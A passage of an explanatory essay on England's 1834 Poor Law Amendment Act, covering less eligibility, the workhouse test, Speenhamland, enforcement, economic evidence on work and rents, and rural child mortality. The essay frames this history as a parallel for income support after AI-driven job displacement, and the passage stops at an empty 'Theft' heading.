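# The 1834 Poor Law and income support after AI displacement

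## What was the 1834 Poor Law, and why did it make relief worse than work?

The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 reorganised public help for the poor in England and Wales. Parliament kept the old guarantee that nobody need starve, but required that anyone on relief be worse off than the lowest-paid labourer who managed without it. Contemporaries called this principle "less eligibility", using "eligible" in its older sense of "desirable". The main instrument was the workhouse, which gave destitute people food and shelter in exchange for labour and confinement. The resulting system, which historians call the New Poor Law, weakened over time and lasted until 1948.

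If AI systems came to do most of the work that people now sell, a large share of the population would live on support that somebody else paid for. Governments would have to choose between austere support, which is low, conditional or unpleasant so as to limit its cost or push people towards work, and generous support, which is high enough for a decent life and has few conditions. Somebody would also have to hold the power to make that choice and to change it later. Britain faced a similar choice in 1834, when the state deliberately cut back a long-established system of support that was expensive by European standards, on a stated theory and with extensive documentation. The parallel is imperfect because farmers and manufacturers in 1834 still wanted the labour of the people they were deterring from relief, whereas employers after AI displacement may not.

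### The Old Poor Law

Compulsory poor relief was more than two centuries old by 1834. The economic historian George Boyer traces it to Acts of 1597–98 and 1601, which Parliament passed after prices had risen faster than wages for a century, four bad harvests in a row had brought famine conditions, and the Crown had dissolved the monasteries and religious guilds that gave charity. Under this system, the Old Poor Law, each parish was responsible for its own poor. Parish officers called overseers taxed occupiers of property through the poor rate and spent the money on putting the able-bodied to work, apprenticing poor children and giving money to people too old or ill to earn. The economists Gregory Clark and Marianne Page, in *Is There Profit in Reforming the Poor?* (2000), count 15,535 parishes and townships that had to run the system.

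Relief was a legal right, but a person could claim it from only one parish, their parish of settlement. Under the Settlement Act of 1662, any other parish could send away a newcomer who looked likely to need help. After 1795 it could do so only once the person had applied for relief. Local magistrates enforced the right to relief, so the people who paid for it did not have the final say on how much was given. Magistrates commonly set the income that counted as subsistence across a group of parishes, approved the overseers' accounts each year, and heard appeals from people whom an overseer had turned away. Clark and Page found one such case in the 1795 accounts of Ardleigh in Essex, where the overseer recorded a payment of 5 shillings (a quarter of a pound) to a John Lilly "on complaint by order".

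Most recipients lived at home, and their parish gave them weekly money or helped with rent and clothing. Administrators called this outdoor relief, and they called help inside a poorhouse or workhouse indoor relief. Parliament had tried to deter claims before, in an Act of 1723 that let parishes refuse relief to anyone who would not enter a workhouse, but many of the workhouses opened under it soon closed. Gilbert's Act of 1782 took the opposite approach. Parishes that joined together under it had to reserve their workhouses for people who could not work, and either find jobs for the able-bodied or support them at home.

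Help for men in work spread in the 1790s. On 6 May 1795, with food prices high, Berkshire magistrates meeting at Speenhamland adopted a scale that guaranteed every household a minimum weekly income, which rose with the price of bread and the size of the family. If the head of the household earned less, the parish made up the difference. It was not the first such scale, but it gave the Speenhamland system its name. Boyer finds that parishes typically used these scales only when food was expensive, as in 1795–96 and 1800–01. Child allowances, usually a small weekly sum for labourers with four or more young children, were widespread in the rural south and east, as was relief for workers whom grain farmers laid off in winter. To calculate allowances in 1832–33, the parish of Todenham in Gloucestershire set a family's weekly need at 1s. 3d. a head, plus 2s. 6d. for the married couple. A couple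 with four children therefore needed 10 shillings, and the parish made up any shortfall in the man's winter wage.

The cost climbed for seventy years. Boyer's series, which uses Peter Lindert's estimates for the share of GDP, runs as follows.

| Period | Relief as a share of GDP (%) | Real relief per head (1803 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1748–50 | 1.0 | 46 |
| 1776 | 1.6 | 64 |
| 1803 | 2.2 | 100 |
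| 1818–20 | 2.7 | 117 (in 1818) |
| 1831 | 2.0 | 108 |
| 1841 | 1.1 | 62 |
| 1851 | 1.1 | 68 |
| 1861 | 0.9 | 60 |

Simon Szreter and his co-authors estimate that spending on poor relief averaged 2% of GDP a year from 1812 until the cuts. They call the 1834 reform the first nationwide austerity programme by a UK government.

It is less clear why spending rose and who benefited. Boyer points to falling incomes in the grain-growing south, where farm labourers' real wages dropped by about 19% between 1767–70 and 1795 while the spinning work that had occupied their wives and children disappeared. Between 15% and 23% of the population there received relief in 1802–03, compared with less than 10% in the north. Men went from about a third of recipients in the south and east in 1760 to nearly two-thirds in 1820. Boyer also holds farmers partly responsible, because large employers dominated the vestry,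 the parish meeting that ran relief. They could dismiss men in winter knowing that shopkeepers, artisans and family farmers would share the cost of feeding them until spring, so some of the relief given to labourers subsidised their employers.

Samantha Williams, a historian at Cambridge, matched 90,000 records from the Bedfordshire village of Campton and the nearby market town of Shefford, and found that relief there went nearly always to the elderly and lone mothers, the University of Cambridge reported. Old people could receive up to 62% of a neighbouring labouring household's income and lone parents up to 37%, while families headed by a couple got little. Two communities cannot overturn county-wide figures, but in these two the idle married men the reformers complained about rarely received relief.

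### The reformers' reasoning

Political economists had attacked the Old Poor Law for decades. Clark and Page's *Welfare reform, 1834* recalls that Adam Smith, Jeremy Bentham, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo all held that it imposed large costs on society and increased poverty. Malthus also blamed it for rapid population growth, since a labourer's allowance rose with each child. After farm labourers revolted in the Captain Swing riots of 1830–31, the government appointed a Royal Commission, which published the *Poor Law Commissioners' Report of 1834* in March of that year. The economist Nassau Senior and Edwin Chadwick, a former secretary to Bentham, wrote it. They had sent questionnaires to parishes across the country and unpaid assistant commissioners out on tour, and they called the result the most extensive body of evidence ever brought to bear on a single subject. They also admitted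 that perhaps half of the written answers were worthless, but printed them all so that nobody could accuse them of selecting. The historian R. H. Tawney later called the Report "brilliant, influential and wildly unhistorical".

Senior and Chadwick believed that strict rules could remove the evils of poor relief and keep its protection. They wrote that if they had thought the evils unavoidable, they would not have hesitated to ask Parliament to abolish relief. They started from a distinction between indigence and poverty. An indigent person could not work, or could not earn a living by working, while a poor person was anyone who had to work to live, which included most of the population. They argued that England was the only country in Europe to have extended public relief from the indigent to the poor, and that this had caused the evils.

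The Poor Law commissioners' remedy was less eligibility, which they called "the first and most essential of all conditions" in a passage that The Victorian Web reproduces. It meant that a pauper's situation must not be, or even appear to be, as desirable as that of the lowest class of independent labourer. They argued that where relief offers as good a life as work, labourers have every reason to give up work for relief. Those who stay in work see their neighbours living as well for less effort, and work less hard themselves. Farmers get less out of them and pay them less, and can pay less still because the parish tops up low wages. As wages fall, more labourers turn to relief. On this account, the poor rate was creating the poverty that it relieved. If paupers were worse off than labourers, the commissioners expected the process to reverse, so that men would look for work, work harder and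 earn more.

Clark and Page record that in Stradbroke, Suffolk, before the reform, a man with three children had a right to 12.25 shillings a week, while farm workers earned 8. If he worked for 8 shillings, the parish added 4.25. If he found a master who paid 10, the parish added 2.25, and he still took home 12.25. Every extra shilling he earned, up to the scale, reduced his relief by a shilling, which economists would now call a marginal tax rate of 100%. He also lost little if a farmer sacked him for idling. Senior and Chadwick made the same point with three labourers at Coggeshall in Essex, each with four children and so a right to 11s. 6d. The good worker earned 10 shillings and drew 1s. 6d. from the parish, the bad worker earned 8 and drew 3s. 6d., and the man whom nobody would employ drew the full 11s. 6d. They wrote that the labourer under this system had "all a slave's security for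 subsistence, without his liability to punishment".

Stradbroke's problem was fairly common. In 81 of the 261 rural parishes for which Clark and Page had figures from 1832–33, nearly a third, the relief scale for a family with three young children was at least as high as the ordinary wage outside harvest time. In the other parishes work paid better, sometimes far better. At Ash next Sandwich in Kent, a family of five could claim 9 shillings, while a farm worker earned 14.25. Even in a parish like Stradbroke, relief matched or exceeded wages only for men with families of a certain size, and a bachelor on 8 shillings had the usual reasons to work.

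Senior and Chadwick saw that many farmers liked the old system, even though it ruined their workers' incentives. It let them hire and dismiss men by the day, and a tenant could ask his landlord for a lower rent if his poor rates were high, but not if the wages he paid were high. Clark and Page add that owners of the tithe, a claim on a share of farm output, paid poor rates but hired few labourers, so they bore part of the cost of subsidising wages. Where the tithe made up 25% to 40% of a parish's property income, the farmers as a group bore only 60% to 75% of any wage subsidy, and each one could find it cheaper to keep wages low and accept some slack work than to pay enough to restore the incentive. The reformers therefore faced opposition from employers as well as labourers, which is partly why they did not trust parishes to reform themselves.

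Senior and Chadwick cited parishes that had already tried strict relief as proof that it worked. At Southwell in Nottinghamshire, relief spending fell from £13,929 in the ten years before the change to £4,005 in the ten years after, and the number of workhouse inmates fell from 80 in the first year to 11 within a couple of years. At Bingham in the same county, the annual bill fell from £1,231 in 1816–17 to £449 in 1831–32. They concluded from such cases that strict relief had six benefits, including steadier industry, higher wages, fewer "improvident" marriages and less discontent. The savings are clear, but the evidence for the other claims came largely from overseers, magistrates and clergymen who had introduced the stricter rules or approved of them. Clark and Page's tests against land rents gave the wider economic claims little support.

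### A test that ran itself

Less eligibility needed a practical method, because relief officers were bad at telling the indigent from the merely poor. An overseer who gave outdoor relief had to find out what a man earned, whether he had looked for work and whether his illness was genuine, and applicants could lie about all of this. The overseer was also their neighbour, and might be their landlord or grocer, so fear, a wish to be popular or the chance of profit could sway him. If he refused relief, a magistrate could overrule him.

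Senior and Chadwick proposed that parishes stop investigating whether able-bodied applicants were destitute and offer them only a place in the workhouse. Anyone who refused, they reasoned, must have some other way to live, and anyone who accepted must be destitute. This "self-acting test", as they called it, would spare parishes inquiries, perjury and appeals. They even suggested that workhouses could admit anyone who would obey the rules, since the rules themselves would keep out people who did not need to be there. They also considered a milder version, in which paupers lived at home and worked for the parish, as hard as independent labourers and for less money. They thought this would be enough in principle, but that local officers could let the work become a formality, and that a well-run workhouse was harder to evade.

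A man's refusal to enter the workhouse was weak evidence that he did not need relief. He might have had a job to go to, but he might also have gone hungry, begged, or lived off relatives who were nearly as poor, and all of these would have counted as success under the test. The evidence for the test was also thinner than the report's confident tone suggests. Thomas Langley, an inspector in the London parish of Marylebone, told the Commission that he had offered 900 able-bodied paupers stone-yard work at piece rates that could bring in 10 to 18 shillings a week, and that only 85 had stayed. Asked how many of the 85 would have stayed for a shilling a day, paid mostly in food, he guessed fewer than ten, but said that he had never seen it tried. The printed exchange includes no question about what had become of the other 815. Senior and Chadwick answered the objection that some honest people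 would suffer by saying that the good of society required it. "The bane of all pauper legislation has been the legislating for extreme cases," they wrote, and they left cases of real hardship to private charity.

Making the workhouse worse than a labourer's cottage was difficult. The Commission found that workhouse inmates nearly always ate better than independent labourers, and that prisoners generally ate better still. Workhouses had to keep inmates alive, and the labourers nearby were themselves close to subsistence, so workhouses could not feed inmates much less and had to be unpleasant in other ways. Clark and Page describe a regime that was wholesome by design but monotonous and confining. *Workhouse labour, less eligibility and the new poor law* (Darwen, 2026) treats compulsory labour as a crucial part of the deterrent. This labour, such as breaking stones or picking old rope apart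 into fibre, is the part that people still remember.

The scheme as written was narrower than people remember. Senior and Chadwick explicitly applied less eligibility only to able-bodied people and their families. They did not propose ending outdoor relief for the aged and the sick. They also wanted separate buildings for old people, children, able-bodied women and able-bodied men, so that the old "might enjoy their indulgences" in peace while the discipline applied to those who could work.

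### What Parliament enacted

Senior and Chadwick had asked Parliament to outlaw outdoor relief to the able-bodied. Parliament declined to do so directly. The *Poor Law (Amendment) Act 1834*, which became law on 14 August, instead created a central authority with the power to impose the ban place by place, at its own pace.

The authority consisted of three Poor Law Commissioners, whom the king appointed and could remove, and who could not sit in the House of Commons. From 1834, local officials throughout England and Wales administered relief under their direction (section 15). The Commissioners could write binding rules for workhouses, parish officers and the management of the poor, though ministers could have a general rule disallowed. They could not order relief for a particular person, and someone whom local officials had refused could not appeal to London. Senior and Chadwick had pressed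 for a central board because they thought local officers were no more likely to carry out detailed instructions than general principles, and because conditions varied too much between districts for Parliament to legislate in detail.

The Commissioners could combine as many parishes as they thought fit into a union (section 26). The parishes in a union shared a workhouse and a board of guardians, which ratepayers and property owners elected on a franchise that gave the wealthier more votes. Magistrates sat on the board by right, but they lost most of their authority to order relief, which had been their most important power under the Old Poor Law. Section 54 gave that power to the guardians, or to the parish's select vestry where there was no board, except that magistrates could still order medical help in sudden and dangerous illness, emergency aid in kind for outsiders, and, under section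 27, outdoor relief for people whom age or infirmity had made wholly unable to work. A body that answered to the people who paid for relief now set its level. Each parish still paid for its own paupers, and it contributed to the shared buildings and staff in proportion to its spending on relief over the previous three years.

The Commissioners needed the written consent of a majority of the guardians, or of the parish's voters, to have a new workhouse built (section 23). Without it, they could only order an existing building to be enlarged or altered, at a cost to any parish of no more than £50 or a tenth of a year's rates, whichever was less (section 25). A union could therefore refuse to build a workhouse.

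The key power was in section 52, which let the Commissioners decide how far, for how long and on what conditions guardians could give outdoor relief to the able-bodied in any particular place. Relief outside those rules was unlawful, and an officer who gave it could not charge it to the accounts. Guardians who thought a rule unsuitable could suspend it for up to thirty days while they put their case to the Commissioners, and in an emergency they could break it if they reported doing so within fifteen days.

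The Commissioners, and the Poor Law Board that replaced them in 1847, used this power in three main orders. The Outdoor Labour Test Order of 1842 applied to unions that had no workhouse or could not enforce the workhouse test, and allowed outdoor relief to able-bodied men only if the union set them to work. The Outdoor Relief Prohibitory Order of 1844 came closest to the Report's proposal. According to Boyer, it forbade outdoor relief to able-bodied men and women unless they were ill or in some sudden emergency. The Outdoor Relief Regulation Order of 1852 widened the use of the labour test for people whom unions supported at home. The Report had wanted to end this practice within two years, but the central authority was still regulating it eighteen years after the Act.

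### How far guardians enforced it

By 1839 the Commissioners had grouped the vast majority of rural parishes into unions, and most of these unions had built workhouses or were building them, though opposition delayed the system in several northern industrial towns. Real relief spending per head fell by 43% between 1831 and 1841, according to Boyer's figures.

In Clark and Page's sample of 1,873 parishes and townships, average spending barely changed in places that had spent less than £0.60 a head before the reform, going from £0.406 to £0.411. In places that had spent more, it fell by about 30%, from £0.972 to £0.684, and the higher the starting point, the deeper the cut. They checked that the high spenders were not simply returning to normal after an unusual year, since parishes that spent heavily in 1831–33 had also done so in 1829–30. They infer that the low-spending parishes had mostly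 been supporting old people and orphans, whom the Act left largely alone, while the high-spending ones had been topping up wages.

Historians have argued for half a century about whether guardians actually stopped giving outdoor relief to the able-bodied. Michael Rose and Anne Digby, in work from the 1970s that Boyer summarises, held that both town and country unions evaded the orders and kept supporting unemployed men at home. In Digby's evidence from the eastern counties, the returns for the early 1840s list very few able-bodied men on unemployment relief or wage allowances, but a significant number on outdoor relief because of illness. She thought much of this "illness" was unemployment recorded under a label the rules allowed. Karel Williams (1981) disagreed, pointing to the falling national count of able-bodied men on relief and the many new workhouses, and concluded that outdoor relief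 to the able-bodied had ended by 1850. Apfel and Dunkley (1985), whom Clark and Page cite, found that at least some counties, including Bedfordshire, applied the reform vigorously.

Lynn Hollen Lees's later study makes it hard to apply Williams's conclusion generally. In three London parishes and six provincial towns around 1850, she found large numbers of men of prime working age still applying for relief, and most of those who received it did so outside the workhouse. Nationally, only 12% to 15% of paupers lived in a workhouse between 1841 and 1871. Williams relied on official categories, which Digby suspects the guardians manipulated, but spending figures do not depend on those categories, and they fell steeply. Most plausibly, the Act ended most of the routine wage top-ups in the rural south, while guardians in many places, especially towns, kept paying unemployed men small sums at home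 because it was cheaper than keeping them in a workhouse. Everyone involved knew that workhouse relief cost more per person, but it was supposed to save money because people would refuse it.

Relief also remained common. The official count for 1841 was 8.3% of the population, but it averaged counts from two single days, and most spells on relief were short, so it missed many recipients. Lees estimates that 18.5% of the population received help at some point that year. From 1850 to 1870, about 10% received relief each year, and perhaps a quarter did over any three years.

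### From the Act to its repeal

- 1834: Parliament passes the Poor Law Amendment Act.
- 1842, 1844 and 1852: the central authority issues the orders that restrict outdoor relief.
- 1847: the Poor Law Board replaces the Commissioners.
- 1870s: in the "Crusade Against Outrelief", unions cut outdoor relief to all classes of pauper, with encouragement from the new Local Government Board but no change in the regulations. The number of people on outdoor relief falls by a third between 1871 and 1876.
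- 1906–11: Liberal governments introduce free school meals, pensions for poor people over 70, and national sickness and unemployment insurance, all outside the Poor Law.
- 1929: Parliament abolishes the unions and hands poor relief to the counties and county boroughs.
- 1934: a new Unemployment Assistance Board takes over support for unemployed people whom insurance does not cover.
- 1948: the National Assistance Act repeals what remains of the Poor Law.

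## Did harsher relief make people work more?

According to Boyer's *Politics and Welfare*, Senior and Chadwick said they had found many parishes where pauperism had reduced farm rents by half or more. They argued that labourers who could count on parish relief worked badly, so farms earned less. If they were right, the relief cuts after 1834 should have made labourers work better, and landowners should have gained far more than they saved in poor rates. Economic historians can test this because the cuts varied so much from parish to parish.

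### What farm rents can reveal

Nobody recorded how hard farm labourers worked before and after the reform, so Clark and Page looked for signs of it in farm rents. Rent is roughly what a farm earns after the tenant has paid wages, poor rates and his other costs. Tenants compete for farms, so anything that makes a farm more profitable tends to raise its rent. Harder work would have done so, but so would better buildings and drainage. The old system may have discouraged such improvements because they increased a farm's poor rate bill, and the rate reached 40% of rental value in some parishes.

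Suppose a parish cut its relief by £100 a year. If rents there rose by £100, landowners gained exactly what the poor lost, and the old relief had only been a transfer. If rents rose by £150, the old relief had also been wasting £50 of output a year, which would fit the Royal Commission's belief that relief was wasteful. If rents rose by only £25, most of the saving went elsewhere, probably into wages, because relief had been covering part of the labourers' pay and farmers had to make up the difference when it was cut.

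Clark and Page took rents after the reform from the tax valuations of 1842. No parish figures survive from before the reform, so they estimated the earlier figures from 5,739 rents on individual plots let between 1820 and 1834. This gave them 2,207 parishes, all mainly agricultural.

A simple comparison of cuts and rents could mislead, because near a growing town, plentiful jobs might have reduced relief and demand for food might have raised rents even without the reform. Clark and Page therefore also ran the test with the cut predicted from each parish's spending before 1834, which later events could not have influenced. This method, known as instrumental variables, works only if earlier spending had no other link to later changes in rent. Clark and Page argue that it had none, because spending depended mostly on local attitudes to welfare.

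Their 2008 draft gives four results.

| Comparison | Change in rent per £1 cut from relief | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cuts alone | +£0.15 | £0.24 |
| Actual cuts, allowing for other factors | −£0.30 | £0.27 |
| Expected cuts alone | +£1.04 | £0.29 |
| Expected cuts, allowing for other factors | +£0.25 | £0.33 |

The other factors are the county, population density, the share of men who worked on farms, and the enclosure of common land. The last row, the fullest estimate, suggests that landowners kept about a quarter of what the parish saved. The true figure probably lies within two standard errors, between a fall of about £0.40 and a rise of about £0.90. That range rules out the Commission's view and narrowly rules out a plain transfer, but landowners may not have gained at all. The estimate from expected cuts alone is almost exactly £1, and its range extends to about £1.60,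 so a reader who distrusted the adjustments could still believe that relief had wasted some output.

The data also warrant caution. Clark and Page estimated the earlier rents from an average of fewer than three plots per parish. They included enclosure partly to check their results against earlier research on how much rents rose when common land became private, and the effect they found was about twice the expected size. Still, the reformers' case required landowners to gain much more than £1 for each £1 cut from relief, and none of the four estimates shows that. Clark and Page conclude in their 2019 article that there is no evidence of any of the social costs the political economists alleged.

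Rents would not reflect a gain that went entirely to labourers, whom the reformers had also expected to earn more. But Boyer concluded in *The New Poor Law and the Agricultural Labor Market, 1834–1850*, a chapter of his 1990 history of the Poor Law, that ending outdoor relief did not raise labourers' living standards. Together with the rent figures, this makes a large improvement in effort unlikely, whether employers or labourers would have gained from it.

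The test also covers only farming parishes, so it cannot show what happened in mill towns or ports. Its rents come from the eight years after the Act, long enough for farmers to notice their men working harder but too short for a generation to grow up with different habits, which the reformers cared about. Because the test compares parishes with each other, it would not detect a change that happened everywhere at once, such as labourers working harder for fear of the workhouse even in parishes that barely cut relief.

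### Whether labourers moved

The Commission also believed that guaranteed relief kept labourers in villages that had no work for them. If so, the parishes with the largest cuts should have lost people to the towns. Clark and Page checked this against the censuses of 1831 and 1841 for 6,948 rural parishes. In the raw figures, however, population grew by 12% on average in the 15% of parishes where relief fell by £0.50 a head or more, and by 8% elsewhere. The most likely reason is that some places had more jobs, which attracted people and reduced the need for relief.

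When Clark and Page used expected cuts instead, the link disappeared. A cut worth about 5% of labourers' wages, twice the average, was associated with a population 0.7% smaller after ten years, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sampled parishes grew much more slowly than England, so many villagers were already leaving, whether or not their parish cut relief. Clark and Page infer that the old system had not trapped large numbers of people in the countryside. However, their data cover population, not employment, so they cannot show whether men who stayed were in work for more of the winter.

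### Blaug's and Boyer's explanations

The economist Mark Blaug argued in *The Myth of the Old Poor Law and the Making of the New* (1963) that the commissioners had misread the old system, and complained that every authority on the subject had repeated their verdict. He thought the payments were too small to change how people behaved and mainly supported the old and the infirm. Relief was modest on average, at about £0.80 a year per head of population in 1829–33, when a labouring family earned perhaps £8 a head. But it could still have discouraged work for some people, such as a father in Stradbroke whose relief fell by a shilling for every extra shilling he earned. Blaug's account also implies that rents should have risen by the full £1 for every £1 cut from relief, but in the fullest estimate they rose by much less.

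Boyer explains the shortfall by how farmers hired. A grain farmer needed many workers at harvest and few in winter, but he had to offer his labourers enough over the year to stop them leaving for another farm or a town. He could hire them by the year, or pay summer wages high enough to last through the winter. It was cheaper to lay them off in winter and let the parish support them, because other ratepayers shared the cost. Large farmers could get their way in the vestry because the biggest property holders had up to six votes each.

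Suppose, as an invented example, that a labourer will stay only if his family receives £28 a year, of which £8 falls in the slack months. A farmer who hires him by the year pays all £28. If the parish covers the slack months instead, and farmers pay three-quarters of the poor rate, the farmers together pay £20 in wages and £6 in rates, and their neighbours pay the other £2. If Parliament stops the winter relief, the farmers save £6 in rates but must pay another £8 in wages, so they can afford slightly less rent. On this account the old system was largely a subsidy to employers, and ending it should not have made anyone work harder, because laid-off men were idle in winter for lack of work. The model also predicts a small fall in rents, which is within the wide range around the fullest estimate.

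Clark and Page dispute part of this. They object that the model assumes each parish had only one farmer hiring labour and set its own relief scale, although magistrates often set it. Boyer's evidence was that relief was highest where farm work was most seasonal and where farmers made up more of the ratepayers. Clark and Page's stronger objection is that if grain farmers were the reason for high relief, towns in the grain-growing south-east should not have been unusually generous. They compared parishes where fewer than two men in ten worked in agriculture with parishes where more than eight in ten did.

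| Region | Relief per head, most urban parishes, 1829–33 | Relief per head, most rural parishes, 1829–33 |
|---|---|---|
| South East | £0.78 | £1.18 |
| Midlands | £0.68 | £0.90 |
| North | £0.25 | £0.77 |
| South West | £0.35 | £0.65 |

Towns in the south-east had hardly any farmers, yet they spent more than twice as much per head on relief as towns in the north or south-west. In a separate comparison of 787 parishes, the share of the county's land under the plough made no significant difference to spending once region was taken into account. Clark and Page conclude that regions simply differed in their taste for welfare. The comparison of towns is the better evidence, because region and grain growing overlap so much that adjusting for region may hide an effect of grain growing. But rural parishes spent more than urban ones in every region, as Boyer's account would suggest. Clark and Page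 also read their rent results as a sign that much of the relief had been subsidising wages. Boyer may be right about what many farmers did with relief, but he may not have explained why the south-east was so generous.

### Child allowances and births

Malthus charged that child allowances encouraged early marriage and larger families. Blaug thought relief had little effect on births. But in *Malthus Was Right After All* (1989), Boyer compared south-eastern parishes in 1826–30 and linked child allowances to higher birth rates, after accounting for labourers' incomes and the supply of housing. A comparison from a single period cannot fully settle whether allowances led to larger families, because parishes with many large families had more reason to pay them.

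Wrigley and Smith (2019), in *Malthus and the Poor Law*, used the 1851 census, the first to break the population down by age, sex and marital status together. They compared marriage patterns between counties that had many farm labourers and had widely adopted Speenhamland scales and other counties, and concluded that Malthus was mistaken. Their evidence weakens the claim that allowances led people to marry young. It bears less directly on Boyer's result, because couples could have had more children without marrying earlier, and because the census came seventeen years after the reform. Clark and Page's population figures are a little more useful here. If allowances had raised births a great deal, parishes that lost the most relief should have grown more slowly in the 1830s, and they did not. But population growth also depends on deaths and migration, so a modest effect on births remains possible.

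### How Speenhamland became a warning

Well into the twentieth century, critics of welfare and critics of capitalism agreed that topping up wages had ruined the rural poor. *In the Shadow of Speenhamland* (Block and Somers, 2003) traces both arguments. Malthus and the Royal Commission blamed labourers' weakened incentive to work. Marx and Engels accepted the Commission's findings but blamed farmers, who could cut a man's wage from eight shillings to seven and leave the parish to pay the difference.

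The social theorist Karl Polanyi gave the story its best-known form in *The Great Transformation* (1944). He wanted to answer the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, who cited Speenhamland as proof that state help for the poor always backfires. Polanyi accepted that it had backfired in this case but argued that it need not do so again. The law at the time banned trade unions, so labourers could not stop farmers from using the parish's money to pay them less. Without that ban, he thought, the same top-ups might have raised wages. Readers mostly remembered the first half of the argument, that guaranteeing a minimum income had held wages down. The historian G. D. H. Cole, who read half the manuscript in 1943, warned Polanyi that he had treated Speenhamland as far more widespread than it was, but Polanyi had already sent the book to his American publisher.

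Polanyi's account of Speenhamland reached the White House in 1969. President Richard Nixon's adviser Daniel Patrick Moynihan was developing the Family Assistance Plan, which would have guaranteed a minimum income to poor families with children. The minimum for a family of four was $1,600 a year, or about $10,000 in 2016 money, according to the news site The Correspondent. Martin Anderson, an aide who opposed the idea, circulated a paper of extracts from Polanyi's account. Nixon asked Moynihan to find out whether Polanyi had the history right, and Moynihan's staff consulted historians.

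The Correspondent credits the paper with completely changing Nixon's mind, but its own account of what followed suggests a smaller effect. Nixon went ahead with the plan. Partly to calm worries about Speenhamland, he added a rule that recipients without jobs must register with the Department of Labor, but he said in private, "I don't care a damn about the work requirement." The House passed the plan by 243 votes to 155 in 1970 and a revised version by 288 to 132 the following year. Both failed in the Senate, where a Republican objected to the cost and Democrats wanted a higher income for recipients. Anderson's paper helped add a work rule to the plan and may have helped shift the public argument towards idleness, but the Senate had other reasons to reject the plan.

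Better evidence on work came later, from government-funded trials of a guaranteed income that were already under way. The trials covered more than 8,500 Americans and compared them with control groups. Paid work fell by an average of 9% per family, mostly among people in their twenties and women with young children. Later checks against official records suggested that part of this drop reflected unreported earnings rather than less work. Speenhamland nevertheless remained part of the debate, and a Canadian newspaper brought it up in 2000 when Prime Minister Jean Chrétien floated a guaranteed annual income.

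Block and Somers argue that the history never supported the warning. One historian sampled sixteen parishes in Berkshire itself and found none that used the bread scale for the whole period to 1834. More than 700 parishes in Essex, Kent and Sussex spent more on relief when wheat was expensive and less as soon as it was cheap, whether or not they had a scale. This does not fit the Commission's belief that paying allowances kept increasing the need for them. Farming did not collapse either. Estimates suggest that wheat output at least doubled between 1811 and 1834, while the number of men in agriculture rose by about 8% between 1811 and 1831. Some of the extra wheat came from newly ploughed land, but even Clark, who is sceptical of a farming boom in these years, thinks output per worker was flat or rose slightly.

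Block and Somers accept that some paupers worked badly. Many of the complaints in the 1834 Report concerned men whom the parish had pushed onto farmers who did not need them. A Cambridgeshire farmer said that when he criticised such men's work, they answered, "if you discharge us, you must keep us". Block and Somers put this down to the make-work schemes, which offered no prospect of a real job and no real threat of losing one. They also doubt that this behaviour spread to men in regular work, who had good reason to avoid the same position. They attribute the rising cost of relief to the loss of paid work, as wheat prices collapsed after 1813, the government's return to the gold standard deepened the slump, and threshing machines replaced winter work that could make up a quarter of a farm's yearly labour.

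Their claim that the guaranteed minimum never became the most a labourer could earn is weaker. They reason that a farmer who cut wages would have lost his best men to farms within walking distance, and they show that money wages, after falling sharply when the Napoleonic Wars ended, recovered a little between 1824 and 1834 while prices fell. But this does not rule out the arrangement Boyer describes, in which farmers left the parish to pay part of a family's income without reducing the total. Clark and Page's rent figures also support Boyer's account. If it is correct, Polanyi was wrong that the top-ups degraded the labourers but partly right about who gained from them.

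Whether a guaranteed income would have the same result depends on what happens to people who turn down a job. Under the Old Poor Law, a parish could refuse an able-bodied man if its officers thought he was shirking, so he could not easily use relief to hold out for better pay. Block and Somers point out that most modern proposals would keep paying someone who quit, which would make it riskier for an employer to cut wages. This argument is theoretical, since no parish before 1834 offered labourers an income on those terms.

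## What did it do to the lives of the poor?

Farm rents provide no evidence that the relief cuts made labourers work harder, but the cuts probably increased deaths among young children in the countryside. Green, Geisler Mesevage and colleagues (2026), in *The new poor law and the health of the population*, estimate that the cuts raised mortality at ages one to four in rural England and Wales by 8% to 10%, and lowered life expectancy at birth there by 2% to 4%. If life expectancy would otherwise have been about 45 years, that is a loss of about one to two years.

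### Child deaths

Green and his co-authors used data from more than 7,700 rural parishes, along with questionnaires and mortality records from the period, according to King's College London's *New study links 19th Century poor law to rising child mortality* (2025). The study covered 307 Poor Law unions, which contained the most rural 30% of the population, according to Szreter, Mooney and colleagues in *The tragedy of the repeated history in Britain of austerity causing mortality*. It compared how far relief spending fell with how many children died. In a 2023 working paper, Green and his co-authors found that a 10% cut in spending went with a rise of roughly 1.5% to 2.0% in early childhood mortality. Szreter and colleagues put the fall in relief at 47% between 1834 and 1838. Scaled proportionally, that cut would raise mortality by 7% to 9%, which is close to the published estimate.

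If 100 of every 1,000 one-year-olds in a district died before their fifth birthday, a 10% rise would mean 110 deaths. No single village would have noticed the difference. Szreter and colleagues point out that nobody measured the effect at the time, when people worried more about the very high death rates in crowded cities such as Manchester and Liverpool.

The loss of child allowances is the most likely cause of the extra deaths. The reformers had targeted payments to large families, and King's College London reports that losing these payments was a key factor, especially in counties that had used Speenhamland scales. Children aged one to four were too young to earn, so they depended on what their parents could buy, and poor nutrition made them more vulnerable to disease. Deaths inside workhouses probably mattered less, since Boyer's figures imply that only about 1% of the population lived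 in a workhouse on a typical day in 1841.

Allowances also help to reconcile the deaths with the evidence from rents. Clark and Page's results suggest that farmers replaced some of the lost relief with higher wages. The parish had paid according to the number of children, but a farmer had no reason to pay a father of five more than a bachelor for the same work. Even if higher wages had fully replaced the relief that labourers lost as a group, the change would have moved money from large families to small ones and to single men.

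The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Szreter and colleagues report a rise of 12.5% for all children under ten, a different age group from the one in the main estimate. The deepest cuts were in the grain counties of the south and east, where low wages could have harmed children's health even without the cuts. Official registration of deaths began only in July 1837, after most of the cuts had been made, so it provides no earlier figures for each district for comparison.

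Historians also disagree about how much money protected children in this period. *Infant and child mortality by socioeconomic status in early nineteenth century England* (Economic History Society) reports little evidence of a broad survival advantage for wealthier families before the nineteenth century. Infections killed the children of the rich too. But the families who lost allowances were near subsistence, where a few shillings could decide how much a child ate. *Living Standards and Mortality since the Middle Ages* (Kelly and Ó Gráda, 2010) found that bad harvests had once raised deaths at every level of English society, and that this link weakened around the time systematic poor relief arrived. The mortality estimate would also help explain why life expectancy did so poorly in the mid-nineteenth century even though real wages were rising.

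### Theft

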